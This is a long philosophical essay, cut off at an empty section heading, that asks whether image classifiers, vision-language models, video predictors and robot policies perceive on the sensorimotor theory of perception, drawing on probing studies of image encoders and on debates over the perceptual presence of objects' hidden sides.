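# Whether passive image, video and multimodal models perceive, on the sensorimotor account of perception

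## The sensorimotor account of perception and the models it is applied to

The sensorimotor account of perception is a theory in philosophy and psychology that perceiving is a way of exploring the world, using a practical grasp of how one's own movements change what one senses. For example, when the eyes turn left, the scene slides to the right, and when a perceiver walks round a jug, the handle comes into view. *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), by the psychologist J. Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë, presents the best-known version of the theory. The more familiar rival view is that the senses deliver input, the brain builds an internal representation of the scene, and the experience of seeing somehow comes with that representation.

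Artificial intelligence (AI) mostly follows the familiar picture of perception. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of systems that join sensing to robot action, quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's line that the world is its own best model, and then describes perception as a pipeline that turns raw sensor readings into a compressed representation. Most models of images and video are even further from the sensorimotor account. They learn from recordings that other people made, and when they run they process whatever picture a user supplies, with no way to move a sensor for a different view. Yet they name objects, describe scenes and continue video clips, often very well, which raises the question of whether they perceive anything. The sensorimotor account seems to imply that they don't, but whether it does depends on what it requires of a perceiver and on which model is being considered.

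Everyone agrees that movement helps perception. Turning round brings other things into view, and sniffing around a room leads to the source of a smell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015) classes this as instrumental dependence, because movement changes the input and perception depends directly only on the input. Action-based theories give action a constitutive role, meaning that action, or the capacity for it, is part of what perceiving is. An intermediate view gives movement an enabling role, in which a creature must move to become a perceiver, but that movement is not part of perceiving. If movement is only instrumental, a machine might perceive without it. Even if animals cannot learn to see without moving, that could be a fact about animals rather than about all perceivers. Only the constitutive claim rules out a motionless perceiver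 whatever its design.

### Laws of the eye and laws of the object

O'Regan and Noë start from the observation that nothing in the nerve impulses themselves marks those from the eye as visual or those from the ear as auditory. To show how a brain might sort them out, they imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel after a sea monster has scrambled its cables. The screens and dials no longer make sense, but the engineers can press levers, watch what changes, and work out which lever drives which motor and which light belongs to which sensor. A *sensorimotor contingency* is a law of the kind they would discover, a regular way in which sensory input changes when the perceiver moves.

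Some of these laws come from the sense organ. When the eye rotates, the image on the retina shifts and distorts in a way that depends on the eye's shape and optics. When the body moves forward the image flows outward, when it moves back the image contracts, and in a blink the image goes blank. These are *apparatus-related* contingencies, and they hold whatever happens to be in front of the eye. (They also serve to tell the senses apart, since a blink does nothing to a sound.)

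*Object-related* contingencies come from the object perceived. A person who gained sight after being blind from birth was surprised by how drastically a round coin's apparent shape changed when it turned, from a circle to an ellipse. Most people no longer notice such changes. O'Regan and Noë propose that the visual quality of shape is the set of all distortions a shape would undergo as it and the viewer moved relative to each other. The set is infinite, but the brain can extract laws from it, and on their view these laws code the shape.

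Their neatest example is a straight line, which they treat as infinitely long for simplicity. If the eye moves along the line, the same receptors stay on its image and the stimulation does not change. If the eye moves off the line, the stimulation changes a lot. This would hold even if the optic nerve were scrambled, or if the retina were corrugated so that the line's image was wiggly. This law identifies straightness whatever the internal code, so the head need not contain a straight picture. But it does require a moving eye, or at least something that serves as one.

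O'Regan and Noë concede that the division between the two kinds of law is rough. For example, an object shows only one face at a time both because the eye has a single point of view and because objects have several sides. They also imagine a neural network that is connected to an eye-like input device and a muscle-like "eye-mover", and that learns how its input depends on its output. It would learn the apparatus-related laws first, since those hold in any reasonably rich setting. It would then acquire a notion of self by separating the parts of its environment that it could systematically control from those it could not, and later a notion of an object as something one can remove from the scene and put back. An ordinary image model lacks the eye-mover.

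### What a perceiver must do with the laws

A camera on a swivel also obeys such laws, so obeying them is not enough for perception. O'Regan and Noë use the example of a guided missile to explain what else is required.

The missile has to home in on an enemy aeroplane while zigzagging to dodge fire, and its movements shift the aeroplane's image in its sights. If the missile turns left, the image moves right; if it slows down, the image shrinks in a predictable way. To track its target, the guidance system must interpret these changes correctly and adapt to them. O'Regan and Noë say that a system that does this is "tuned to" the laws that govern aeroplane tracking and has "mastery" of them, keeping the word in quotation marks. If the guidance system is out of order, its camera still samples the scene and the information still registers, but the system makes no proper use of it and has lost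 its mastery of tracking. The incoming pictures might be as good as before, but they no longer guide the steering properly.

They draw two conditions for vision from the example. The animal must be exploring its environment in a way governed by both kinds of contingency, and the animal, or its brain, must be tuned to those contingencies, by which they mean that it is actively exercising its mastery of them.

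Mastery depends on what a system is for and where it normally operates. If the same guidance system were put into a fairground ride, they suggest, it might need scary lunges and sudden accelerations that a real missile would avoid, so mastery would involve a different set of laws. Even the broken system has, in their words, "a kind of ineffectual mastery". The fairground example varies only which laws of movement a system must master. It therefore does not justify counting an image classifier's grasp of how pictures go with labels as sensorimotor mastery, because movement plays no part in that grasp. This is so even though, as a defender of image models might argue, the classifier is for sorting pictures, normally operates on a stream of them, and sorts them superbly.

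The knowledge that perception requires on this account is practical. Nobody can describe how the image of a convex surface deforms under every possible eye movement, yet someone with new glasses notices at once that things seem to move when the head turns, because the brain registers a departure from the usual sensorimotor laws. Perceiving also requires exercising mastery of these laws at the time. A guidance system might store programs for following several types of aeroplane, and so have mastery of them all, but it uses each program only while following an aeroplane of that type. Similarly, a person retains the laws for countless objects, but sees a particular bottle or face only while exercising the relevant ones. By analogy, whatever a trained network has stored in its weights would be latent mastery at most. The theory also needs an account of how the network uses what it has stored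 when it processes a picture.

People can pick out a target picture from a series shown at one every 125 milliseconds, too fast for an eye movement, and within 150 milliseconds the cortex holds information about whether a picture contains an animal. This looks very like what an image classifier does. O'Regan and Noë answer that the pictures in such experiments are highly familiar, that viewers may rely on a few telltale features, and that this is probably not seeing in the normal sense. They cite an experiment in which people had to learn three unfamiliar symbols, rather like Chinese characters, that vanished as soon as the eyes moved. Learning took hundreds of trials, and afterwards people often failed to recognise a symbol that appeared half a degree from its old position. This is decent evidence that people learn badly when their eyes must keep still, but much weaker evidence that recognition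 at a glance is not perception. That claim seems to rest on the theory's own definition of perception.

In their reply to the critics whose comments appeared with the paper, they are more accommodating than in the paper itself. They write that experience requires knowledge of how movement affects stimulation, not action itself, so what matters is the consequences of *potential* movement. A paralysed person can see, provided that she once had some control over her visual input. They also allow shifts of attention to count alongside shifts of the eye, even where no muscle is involved. This is hard to reconcile with the condition that the animal must be exploring its environment, unless "exploring" includes much that happens while the body is still.

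### Visual awareness, in drivers and in machines

A driver deep in conversation steers round traffic and keeps pace with the red car ahead without noticing that it is red. Her brain is tuned to the relevant sensorimotor contingencies, and some of them guide her steering, but O'Regan and Noë compare her to an automatic pilot with respect to the car's colour. She becomes *visually aware* of the colour when she thinks about it, mentions it, or lets it influence a decision, and they say that she strictly *sees* the red only then. On their account, visual awareness comes in degrees, and it consists of exercising mastery of the contingencies and using that exercise in thought and planning.

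In a note, they extend this to machines, writing that machines are aware to precisely the extent that they can plan and behave rationally. They judged that extent to be small in 2001, because the machines of the day planned poorly and interacted with their surroundings in few ways. They would have been more willing to attribute awareness to a chess computer that lost on purpose to avoid upsetting a child. Poor planning is a much weaker reason to doubt that machines are aware now than it was then. But the main text treats thought and planning as an addition to sensorimotor mastery, so a program that reasons about pictures without any such mastery does not qualify, although the note read on its own would imply that any program that reasons well has a fair amount of awareness.

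### Five kinds of model

Developers train an *image classifier* on labelled still images, adjusting the network until its output matches the labels. The trained network takes one image and returns a score for each category. *The machine learning analogy of perception*, a post on the neuroscientist Romain Brette's website, lists three differences between this set-up and an animal's situation. The classifier receives independent images rather than a continuous flow, its input is ready-made rather than largely produced by its own actions, and someone outside the system decides the categories. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), which describes a rival design that learns by moving a sensor over objects, adds that deep vision networks typically take in a large, high-resolution area at once, so there is little need to look around.

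A *vision-language model* joins an image encoder to a language model. It learns from images paired with text, and usually also from example questions and answers. Given a picture and a question, it writes a reply. Much of what people now call multimodal AI works this way, sometimes with sound or video as further inputs.

A *video predictor* is trained on recorded clips without labels. Its developers hide part of each clip, often the later frames, and train the model to fill in the missing part, either as pixels or in a more abstract internal code. The model can then continue clips that were not in its training data. The camera may have moved during the recording, but the model did not control that movement.

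An *action-conditioned world model* predicts the next observation from past observations and a chosen action, so its training data must include actions or a substitute for them. When the model is used, a person may supply the actions from a keyboard, or a planning program may try several and compare the predicted results. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, list world models among the formal tools that let an agent anticipate how its input will change under its own actions. In principle, this relation between action and input is close to a sensorimotor contingency.

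A *vision-language-action policy*, or VLA, is a vision-language model that developers have trained further to output robot commands, commonly on demonstrations in which a person steered the robot. When the model controls a robot, it receives a camera image and outputs a command that moves the robot's arm, which changes the next image it receives.

### Passive in training and passive in use

These systems can be passive in training, meaning they learned from recordings they did not produce, or passive in use, meaning nothing they do can change their input. A *passive model*, in the full sense, is passive in both ways.

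| | In use, cannot change its input | In use, can change its input |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned from recordings it did not produce** | Image classifier; vision-language model with a fixed picture; video predictor | VLA trained on human demonstrations; world model trained on others' recordings and coupled to a planner that drives a robot |
| **Learned from input that its own actions produced** | Vision network taken from a trained robot and run on stored footage | Robot or game-playing agent that learns by trial and error and is still acting; world model that such an agent learns and uses |

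World models appear twice in the table because the name describes what a model predicts, not who chose the actions in its data or where its next input comes from. A world model that runs only on its own predicted frames fits the table badly, because its input changes with the action but no outside world corrects it.

Two of O'Regan and Noë's examples sit in opposite corners. The paralysed person belongs at the bottom left: she cannot now change her visual input but once could, and they say she sees. The missile belongs at the top right. It has no learning history, since engineers built in whatever it "knows", but O'Regan and Noë still grant it mastery of a sort. So the 2001 paper does not obviously require active training and, read with the reply to critics, does not obviously require movement now. The theory's verdict looks firmest for a system in the top left corner, which has neither.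 Later versions of the theory use different criteria. Myin and Degenaar's *Enactive Vision*, for instance, defines being attuned as a sensitivity acquired through a history of interactions, which would put the top right corner in doubt as well.

### The argument against passive models

The case against passive models goes like this:

1. Perceiving requires exercised mastery of how one's own movements change one's sensory input.
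2. A passive model makes no movements that change its input.
3. So a passive model does not perceive.

The argument has a gap between its second and third lines, because the paralysed person makes no such movements either. The model's history fills this gap. The model never had any control over its input, so it never acquired mastery of that control, whereas someone who once moved her eyes still has mastery to exercise. This assumes that the mastery can come only from moving, which the missile example makes doubtful, or at least that nothing in the recordings can take the place of moving.

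O'Regan and Noë come closest to the argument in their reply to the philosopher Ned Block. Block had objected that the contingencies available to a paralysed and almost blind person would be simple enough to program into a laptop, and that the laptop plainly would not then have that person's visual experience. They answered that this would not give the laptop *knowledge* of the contingencies in the relevant sense, which is familiarity with how stimulation varies with bodily movement, and that it is hard to see how a machine without a body could have that. Rafiee and Sutton make a related complaint about video generators, which they think are competent only as long as the world keeps behaving like the training data.

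The argument concerns what perceiving is, not how well models will score on tests. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for multimodal models, calls the sensorimotor account the strongest version of the view that vision is active. It predicts from that wider view that a vision system that cannot repeatedly redirect its sensors will fail at perceptual problems that people solve routinely. The prediction is worth testing, but a passive model that passed every such test would not refute the first premise, since a sensorimotor theorist could reply that the model had reached the right answers without perceiving. Failure would not establish the premise either, because the view that movement merely helps perception would explain the failure just as well.

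Those who think passive models perceive can try to weaken the first premise. Perhaps perception requires only a grasp of how appearances vary with viewpoint, regardless of who moves, and a large enough set of photographs contains that information. Or perhaps movement merely enables perception, and only in animals. The second premise can be challenged for particular systems. A vision-language model that can crop and enlarge part of a picture changes its next input, and a vision-language-action model changes its input by moving an arm. The question is then whether these changes are the right sort of movement and whether the model has mastered them. One can also accept the argument but limit its conclusion to classifiers, video predictors and vision-language models given a fixed picture, leaving the case of robots open.

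"Perceive" also has more than one meaning in these disputes. Perceiving something, being visually aware of it and having an experience of it are different things, and a system might have one without another. The missile has a modest mastery of its contingencies but does no thinking with it. A vision-language model is nearly the reverse, since it uses what is in a picture for reasoning, planning and speech but doesn't explore anything. On the 2001 conditions neither is visually aware, for opposite reasons. Someone who cares mainly about whether a system can think and talk about what is in front of it may reasonably find the sensorimotor condition irrelevant.

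It is harder to say whether a model has experience. O'Regan and Noë think that experience needs no further ingredient. They say seeing has its felt, sensory character because movements of the body change the input from the thing seen ("bodiliness") and sudden changes in the thing seize one's attention ("grabbiness"). A robot with both, which also used its sensorimotor knowledge in planning and acting, would have perceptual experience. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio objected that a good ping-pong-playing robot already meets the conditions and surely has no visual experience. O'Regan and Noë replied that such a robot's sensorimotor skills are far too simple and that it lacks intentions, concepts and language. Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal, rejected the whole approach because he held that seeing is feeling, and that no account of input and output explains why any of the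 processing is felt. If he is right, satisfying every sensorimotor condition would not settle whether a robot has experience, and an argument about the exercise of mastery would not settle whether a passive model does.

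## Whether regularities of viewpoint learned from still images count as sensorimotor knowledge

One reply to the argument against passive models is that photographs already contain what a perceiver needs to know about viewpoint. Millions of people have photographed chairs, and their pictures together cover almost every viewpoint, even though nobody photographs one chair from every side. A network that learns from these pictures, in no particular order, meets front views, side views and views from above of nearly identical objects, and it could learn how those views are related. The coverage is uneven because photographers choose where to stand. El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, note that people and animals mostly face the camera, and that pictures of a car with more than one wheel in view are mostly side views.

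Much of the evidence concerns DINOv2 and its larger successor DINOv3, two image encoders from Meta. An image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers called features, usually one list for each small patch. Meta trained DINOv2 on 142 million images and DINOv3 on about 1.7 billion, without labels. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method. A program takes several random crops from one image, flips some of them left to right, and changes their colours or blurs them. One copy of the network, the student, processes all the crops. Another copy, the teacher, processes only two large ones. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Training adjusts the student until its outputs match the teacher's.

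Moving a crop window sideways across an image has roughly the effect of turning the eye, and enlarging a small crop has roughly the effect of stepping closer. But cropping can't reveal the back of a chair, as walking around it would, and flipping the image produces a mirror image of the chair that can't be seen by walking around it. The network also never receives the position of the crop. Training pushes it to give the same output wherever the crop came from, and so to ignore the changes that a perceiver is supposed to master on the sensorimotor account.

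### Two ways to code a tilted coin

Let x be a view of an object, g a change of viewpoint, g·x the view after that change, and f(x) the network's code for the view. The code is *invariant* if it stays the same when the viewpoint changes, so that f(g·x) = f(x). It is *equivariant* if it changes systematically with the viewpoint, so that f(g·x) = ρ(g)f(x), where ρ(g) is an operation on the code that corresponds to g.

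A coin 2 centimetres across, seen face-on from far enough away that perspective hardly matters, has a circular outline. If it tilts by an angle θ about its vertical axis, the outline becomes an ellipse that is still 2 centimetres tall but only 2 cos θ centimetres wide, so at 60° it is 1 centimetre wide. An invariant code might be "disc, 2 cm" in both cases. An equivariant code might be the pair (2 cm, θ), which a further tilt of α would change to (2 cm, θ + α). Because the pair includes the angle, one can use it to work out how the coin looks now and how it will look after any further tilt, neither of which can be worked out from "disc, 2 cm" alone.

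For O'Regan and Noë, a shape's visual quality is made up of the distortions it undergoes with movement. An invariant code discards where the present view falls among those distortions, which a perceiver needs in order to know what a movement would do next. The equivariant code keeps this information and so is closer to mastery. A perceiver also needs something invariant, since she sees one round coin as the view changes, but the first member of the pair supplies this.

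However, equivariance is too easy to achieve to count as mastery by itself. An invariant code satisfies the definition if ρ(g) is the operation that changes nothing. An unprocessed copy of a picture also satisfies it, because the copy shifts by ten pixels when the picture does. To have anything like mastery, a system must be able to apply ρ(g), that is, work out from its present code and a given movement what its code would become.

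A single picture also doesn't settle what ρ(g) should do. An ellipse 1 centimetre wide and 2 tall could be the coin at 60° or an oval badge seen face-on. Another 30° of tilt turns the coin edge-on, reducing it to a line, but narrows the badge only to about 0.87 centimetres. A viewer who can move can find out which it is by moving, but a network that learned from photographs has to rely on the fact that small metal discs with heads on them are usually round, which it can learn well from photographs.

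### The straight line without an eye

O'Regan and Noë's straight line is a purer case, because it doesn't depend on what objects are usually like. If φ(m) is the stimulation of the eye after a movement m, and φ(0) the stimulation before it, then φ(m) = φ(0) for any movement along an infinitely long line. If the optic nerve is scrambled in some fixed way P, then P(φ(m)) = P(φ(0)), because the same input gives the same output. The law therefore holds for any wiring, and O'Regan and Noë call it an intrinsic property of straight lines.

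Something close to this law is present in a single photograph. If a small window slides along the horizon in a picture of the sea, its contents barely change, but if it slides upwards, the sea gives way to sky. A program that had the pixels in order and could steer the window could discover the law from that one picture. In DINO's training, the window jumps at random and the network never receives the size or direction of the jump. The network is also trained to give matching outputs whether the window has moved along the horizon or away from it. This training therefore does little to teach the network the law.

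In *A Sensorimotor Perspective on Grounding the Semantic of Simple Visual Features*, Laflaquière (2018) simulated an agent that discovers the law by moving. Its eye had 25 light-sensitive cells scattered at random over a disc, each with a random response curve, so the agent could not directly compare the cells' readings. Two motors shifted the eye sideways and up or down. The agent made 1,000 random movements over each small pattern, then computed how many independent directions of movement changed its input. If only one does, the pattern is an edge, and the direction that changes nothing gives the edge's orientation. If none does, the patch is uniform. The agent recovered the orientations correctly. But every pattern was a smooth gradient or a sharper edge, so the agent never had to tell an edge from a corner. The simulation also put its eye back in the same place after each movement.

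An earlier paper, *Grounding the Experience of a Visual Field through Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Laflaquière, 2017), makes the stronger claim that an agent with no prior knowledge of its sensor can discover such regularities only by exploring, and that passively extracted knowledge would not tell it how to move. The first part seems too strong. Neighbouring cells in an eye usually receive similar light, so even if their signals were scrambled, an agent with enough still pictures could probably work out much of the layout from which cells vary together. Developers give image models the layout anyway, by supplying the pixels in order. The second part is harder to dispute. Photographs contain no motor commands, so an agent could not learn from them which command turns the eye left.

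### Depth and viewpoint in image-trained networks

To test whether an encoder's features contain information about depth or viewpoint, researchers usually freeze the encoder and train a small network, called a *probe*, to predict them from the features. El Banani and colleagues did this for depth and surface orientation in 2024. With DINOv2's features, the predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for 93% of pixels in indoor scenes. With the features of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, the figure was 52%. They found DINOv2's success surprising because it is unclear why its kind of training should teach anything about depth.

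They also tested whether the features stay consistent between views, this time without a probe. Given two photographs of the same object, they matched points in one to the points with the most similar features in the other. When the viewpoints differed by less than 30°, 90.6% of DINOv2's matches were close to the right spot on the object, but between 90° and 120° only 32.0% were. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, fell from 91.2% to 11.1%. With chairs seen from very different angles, it confused one leg with another, apparently because its features combined "chair leg" with "on the right of the picture".

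El Banani and colleagues conclude that the models are consistent across similar views but do not represent three-dimensional shape consistently. They raise the possibility that the models store separate views, as in a theory of human shape perception in which a graph links the views of an object. This could fit the sensorimotor account if the links corresponded to movements, but the matching test does not measure whether the models link views.

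Newer encoders do better. *DINOv3* (2025) repeats the matching test and reports 64.4% correct matches overall, 4.3 percentage points more than DINOv2. According to *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026), DINOv3 adapted to estimate relative depth outperforms the Depth Anything series, which was built for that task.

In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) stored an encoder's features for labelled objects seen from some angles, then used them to outline the same kinds of object seen from other angles. With four reference angles between 0° and 90°, DINOv3 scored 0.809, where 1 is perfect overlap with the true outlines. With one reference angle, it scored 0.773, while another encoder, TIPS, fell from 0.667 to 0.462. Lilova and colleagues suggest that DINO's features may be stable because it was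 trained to match altered versions of the same image. But features that didn't change at all between views would also do very well on this task, so a high score is mainly evidence of invariance. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) shows that such invariance can imply little about 3D understanding, since DINOv2's features match very well across views but do poorly when a probe has to infer global three-dimensional properties from them.

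Mental rotation is a better test, because a fully invariant code would fail it. In the original version, by the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, people see two pictures of an unfamiliar block figure and judge whether the second shows the same figure rotated or its mirror image. Mason and colleagues made 20,000 such pairs, plus sets of rotated text and of fruit on a table, and trained a small classifier on the features from each layer of several encoders. When the viewpoint moved only horizontally around the figure, every family of encoder in the main comparison carried some usable information in at least one layer. When the viewpoint could change freely, only the largest DINOv3 they tested carried any, at around its eighteenth layer. An encoder trained to sort images into categories did worse than the others, perhaps because sorting rewards ignoring pose. In most of the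 models, the information was strongest in the middle layers and weakened towards the last.

They also plotted DINO's features for a block figure as it turned through 360°. In a middle layer, the features formed a smooth circle that followed the angle of rotation, as we would expect if turning the figure corresponded to a simple operation on the code. This is the most direct evidence here that a network can learn something equivariant from photographs. However, it came from the easier kind of rotation, and in the main experiment the classifier that solved the problems had learned from labelled pairs.

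### Information, use and know-how

Findings like these show that information about viewpoint can be decoded from the networks' features, which is a weaker claim than that the networks have implicit knowledge of viewpoint. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) argues that a probe on a frozen network only reads out geometry that is already there. The information must come from the features, but a probe trained on thousands of correct answers can add substantial computation of its own to extract it. A probe on the camera of O'Regan and Noë's broken missile could also give the aeroplane's position accurately while the missile flew in the wrong direction, so decodable information is not enough for mastery even by their fairly relaxed standard.

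A model *uses* information if altering that information would change what the model does. Pose information fades in the later layers, which suggests that most of these encoders use rather little of it in their final outputs, although it may help with some intermediate step. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) illustrates the difference between having information and using it. People and models saw three pictures, two of one object from different angles and one of a different object, and had to pick the odd one out. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfection is 100, people scored 78.9. DINOv2 scored 28.5 when its answer was taken to be the picture whose features were least like the others'. VGGT, a network that takes DINOv2's features as its input, scored 83.0, which is not significantly different from the human score.

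VGGT's developers trained it on sets of pictures of the same scene taken from different places, and it learned to predict the depth in each picture and the position of the camera. Nobody trained it on the odd-one-out task. Bonnen and colleagues got its answers by comparing the pictures in pairs and using VGGT's confidence in its depth predictions, which drops when two pictures do not fit together. Since VGGT receives the pictures through DINOv2, DINOv2's features must already have carried enough information for a human-level score, but DINOv2 had no means of using it. VGGT is as passive as DINOv2, so movement of its own does not explain the difference between them, but information about the camera's position may well explain it.

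Tests of reasoning show a similar gap. *The 3D-PC* (2024) compared 33 people with more than 300 networks on photographs of natural scenes. Nearly all the networks approached or exceeded human accuracy at judging which of two things was nearer. The benchmark also tested *perspective-taking*, working out what someone sees from another position. The paper concludes that current training is well suited to teaching networks basic three-dimensional properties, but not to teaching them to reason about those properties as people do. *Decoupling the components of geometric understanding in Vision Language Models* (2025) gave geometry puzzles to people and to a version of Google's Gemini. Rotating the figures did not significantly affect people's performance. Gemini did nearly as well as people when the figures were rotated by 90°, but much worse at other angles, and worst when each figure had its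 own random angle. This result covers only one model, from early 2025 or before, and later models may well be steadier.

On the sensorimotor account, knowledge is practical when it guides movement. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) describes a system that partly meets this condition. It builds a three-dimensional representation of an object, chooses a rotation, applies it, compares the result with a second object, and repeats until the two line up. Its knowledge of what rotation does helps it choose the next action. The rotations all happen inside the model, so the outside world can't correct it if it represents the object wrongly. This is still much closer to know-how than a circle in DINO's features that DINO doesn't use to choose actions.

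### Ryle's thimble

The best case for crediting an image model with sensorimotor knowledge comes from a passage that O'Regan and Noë quote to support their view. In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a person who is looking at a thimble and, being familiar with thimbles, is "ready to anticipate, though he need not actually anticipate", how its appearance will change as he comes closer or backs off. He does not have to move, or even imagine moving. O'Regan and Noë take a similar example from Donald MacKay, in which a hand resting on a bottle receives very little stimulation. The person still feels a bottle, because the brain is tuned to what would happen if the hand slid.

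If readiness is enough for a motionless observer, there is no obvious reason to require more of a motionless network. In a DINOv3 layer where the views of an object lie on a circle, the current view's position relative to the others carries information about how the object would look from the next angle. The network learned this from past pictures of objects, much as Ryle's observer got his readiness from thimbles he had seen before.

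But the observer is ready for how the thimble will look *if he approaches it*, and an image encoder has no input for movement. The circle puts neighbouring views next to each other, but getting from one to the next takes a probe or a researcher with a plot. Ryle adds that when the observer does move, the thimble "looks as he was prepared for it to look". If it shrank as he approached, he would be startled, just as someone with new glasses notices that the scene moves oddly. DINOv3 processes each picture separately, so if it received a series in which the thimble shrank with every step towards it, it would encode them all without detecting the anomaly.

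VGGT is a harder case for this reply. It takes several views together, estimates the camera position for each, and its confidence scores drop when the views do not fit one object, which is at least a modest counterpart to being startled. Models that generate unseen views can take the new viewpoint as an input, which supplies the "if". VGGT has learned how an object's appearance depends on the camera's position, which is a good part of what O'Regan and Noë mean by object-related contingencies. But none of these models connects a change of viewpoint with anything it does. VGGT therefore does not meet the standard O'Regan and Noë used against Block's laptop, which is familiarity with how stimulation varies with bodily movement.

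A theorist who wants more has to explain why it matters who moves the camera. The most plausible answer is that a perceiver uses these laws to get the view she needs, by tilting the coin or walking round to see whether the jug has a handle. VGGT can estimate where the camera was, but it cannot move the camera to get a better view.

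## The unseen sides of objects and models that generate new views

A jug looks like a solid thing with a far side even before a perceiver walks round it. Noë (2006), in *Experience of the world in time*, calls this *perceptual presence* and regards it as the central problem for a theory of perception. He offers a solution in *Action in Perception* (2004).

Noë's usual example is a tomato on a table. The viewer sees only the front, and knows it, yet the tomato doesn't look like an empty façade. In *Varieties of Presence* (2012), he finds the same puzzle in colour and shape. A wall looks uniform in colour although its brightness varies from patch to patch, and a window looks rectangular although its outline from where the viewer stands is a trapezium. In each case something seems present in the scene although, strictly speaking, it is out of view.

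### Presence as access

Noë answers that the back of the tomato is present because it is available. The viewer understands, without putting it into words, that a small movement of her head or body would bring the back into view. The tomato's insides are not present in the same way because no such movement would reveal them.

This can't be the whole answer, because a few steps would also bring the hallway outside into view, and the hallway is not visually present to someone sitting in a room. Noë therefore requires a two-way relation. The viewer's movements must be able to bring the hidden part into view, and the thing's movements must change what she senses. If the tomato rolls over, she will see it, but she won't see a chair fall over in the hallway.

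Bence Nanay challenges this answer with the example of a cat behind a picket fence, its tail hidden by a picket. In *Perception and imagination*, Nanay (2009) argues that our sense of the hidden tail depends on knowing what cats' tails look like, whereas our access to it does not. This objection seems to fail, because Noë holds that access depends on understanding, including conceptual understanding. Nanay's better objection is that if the cat gives its tail a tiny wag that stays behind the picket, nothing changes for the viewer, just as nothing would change if the cat were next door. Noë could reply that a bigger wag would show through the fence but not through the wall. In a 2021 article, however, Noë counts what is behind the viewer's head and beyond the walls of the room as present, so he may no longer want a sharp line between the two cases.

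Drawings are harder for Noë to explain. When a drawn square covers part of a drawn circle, people see a whole circle that continues behind the square, although no movement of the head could reveal the rest of it. Noë might say that viewers have expectations about what they would see if they could look behind the square. Nanay answers that people also have expectations about how a cat thousands of miles away would look. He adds that an expectation about a hidden part must represent that part somehow, but this doesn't settle how the viewer represents it.

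### Belief, imagery and unconscious completion

The simplest rival view is that the viewer sees the front and believes there is a back. Noë replies that someone can believe there is money in a purse without the purse looking as if there is. Nanay adds a drawing in which an object has the front of a horse showing on one side and the back of a horse on the other. Judging by the other horses in the picture, these should belong to two horses, but people see one extremely long horse. If they were inferring a belief from what they know about horses, they should have concluded that there were two.

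Nanay himself thinks that people represent hidden parts by *mental imagery*, the kind of quasi-perceptual state involved in picturing an apple with one's eyes shut. Imagery can be passive and unintended, so he does not claim that viewers deliberately visualise the backs of things. But he thinks imagery represents the tail of a cat in the next room in the same way as the hidden tail of a cat behind a fence, while accepting that only the second is perceptually present. Something besides imagery must then account for the difference. He also suggests that imagery explains presence because having an image of a thing feels like seeing it, but the image of the cat next door should feel like that too.

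A third view is that the visual system completes objects automatically, whatever the viewer believes. The best evidence for it comes from a conjuring trick in which the audience mistakes a hollow half-ball for a whole ball. In *Illusory visual completion of an object's invisible backside can make your finger feel shorter* (2016), Ekroll, Sayim and colleagues asked 22 people to balance such a shell on a fingertip, look at it from directly above, and point to where they felt the fingertip was. They were familiar with the shell, and the fingertip was touching the inside of its top. Yet they pointed too low by about 22% of the imaginary ball's diameter, as if the finger had shrunk to make room for the ball. The error grew with the size of the shell and almost disappeared when they pointed to the top of the shell instead.

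In a second experiment, with 18 students, the effect was about four times as large when people reported where they felt the fingertip as when they reported where they knew it to be. A transparent shell and a flat disc produced no significant effect. Ekroll and colleagues conclude that people's experience of hidden backs is sometimes a genuine perceptual representation rather than guesswork or imagery. Their case is strong against guesswork but weaker against imagery, because Nanay's kind of imagery is involuntary and could also persist when the viewer knows better.

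Noë objects that completion theories leave out part of what needs explaining. Nakayama, He and Shimojo propose that people see whatever most probably produced the image. Noë says that even if the visual system settles on a cube in this way, we still don't know why people experience the cube's far side as present but out of view, instead of simply as present or not at all.

The finger experiment is also awkward for Noë, since the participants knew that turning the hand over would reveal a hollow shell. He allows that a viewer's sense of access can be mistaken, but this makes presence depend on what she expects to see rather than on the access she has. *Sensorimotor Expectations and the Visual Field* describes the sensorimotor theory this way, as the view that hidden sides seem accessible because of expectations about what movement would reveal. If so, the theories are less opposed than they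 look. The visual system may complete the ball automatically, and the completed part may seem out of view because the viewer expects to have to move to see it.

### How a model produces a new view

A *view-synthesis model* takes a picture and a change of camera position, and returns a picture from the new position. An early example is DeepMind's Generative Query Network (2018), which worked on simple simulated scenes. Zero-1-to-3 (2023) could start from a single photograph of an ordinary object. Its developers trained Stable Diffusion further on pictures of digital 3D objects rendered from known camera positions.

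A model of this second kind works as follows:

1. The user supplies a picture x and a camera change g, such as "180° round the object at the same height and distance", written as a few numbers.
2. The network turns x into features and combines them with g.
3. It starts from an image of pure random noise and removes the noise in many small steps, with x and g guiding each step.
4. The result is a new picture, y. Different starting noise gives a different y.

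Developers train the model on pairs of pictures of the same object. They add noise to the second picture and adjust the network until it can recover that picture from the first one, the noisy copy and the change in camera position. The model doesn't choose any of the camera positions.

Mathematically, the model draws a sample from p(y | x, g), the probability of each possible new view given the old view and the camera change. If s stands for everything about the object, including the parts that x leaves out, then

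p(y | x, g) = Σ p(s | x) · p(y | s, g),

where the sum runs over all the objects that s might be. The first factor says how likely each object is, given the picture. The second says how each object would look from the new position. The network never writes out this sum, but a perfectly trained one would produce views with the frequencies that it implies. This comes close to the theory that the visual system plays the odds, except that the model picks an answer at random in proportion to the odds, where the visual system is supposed to settle on the likeliest.

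### A mug with its handle hidden

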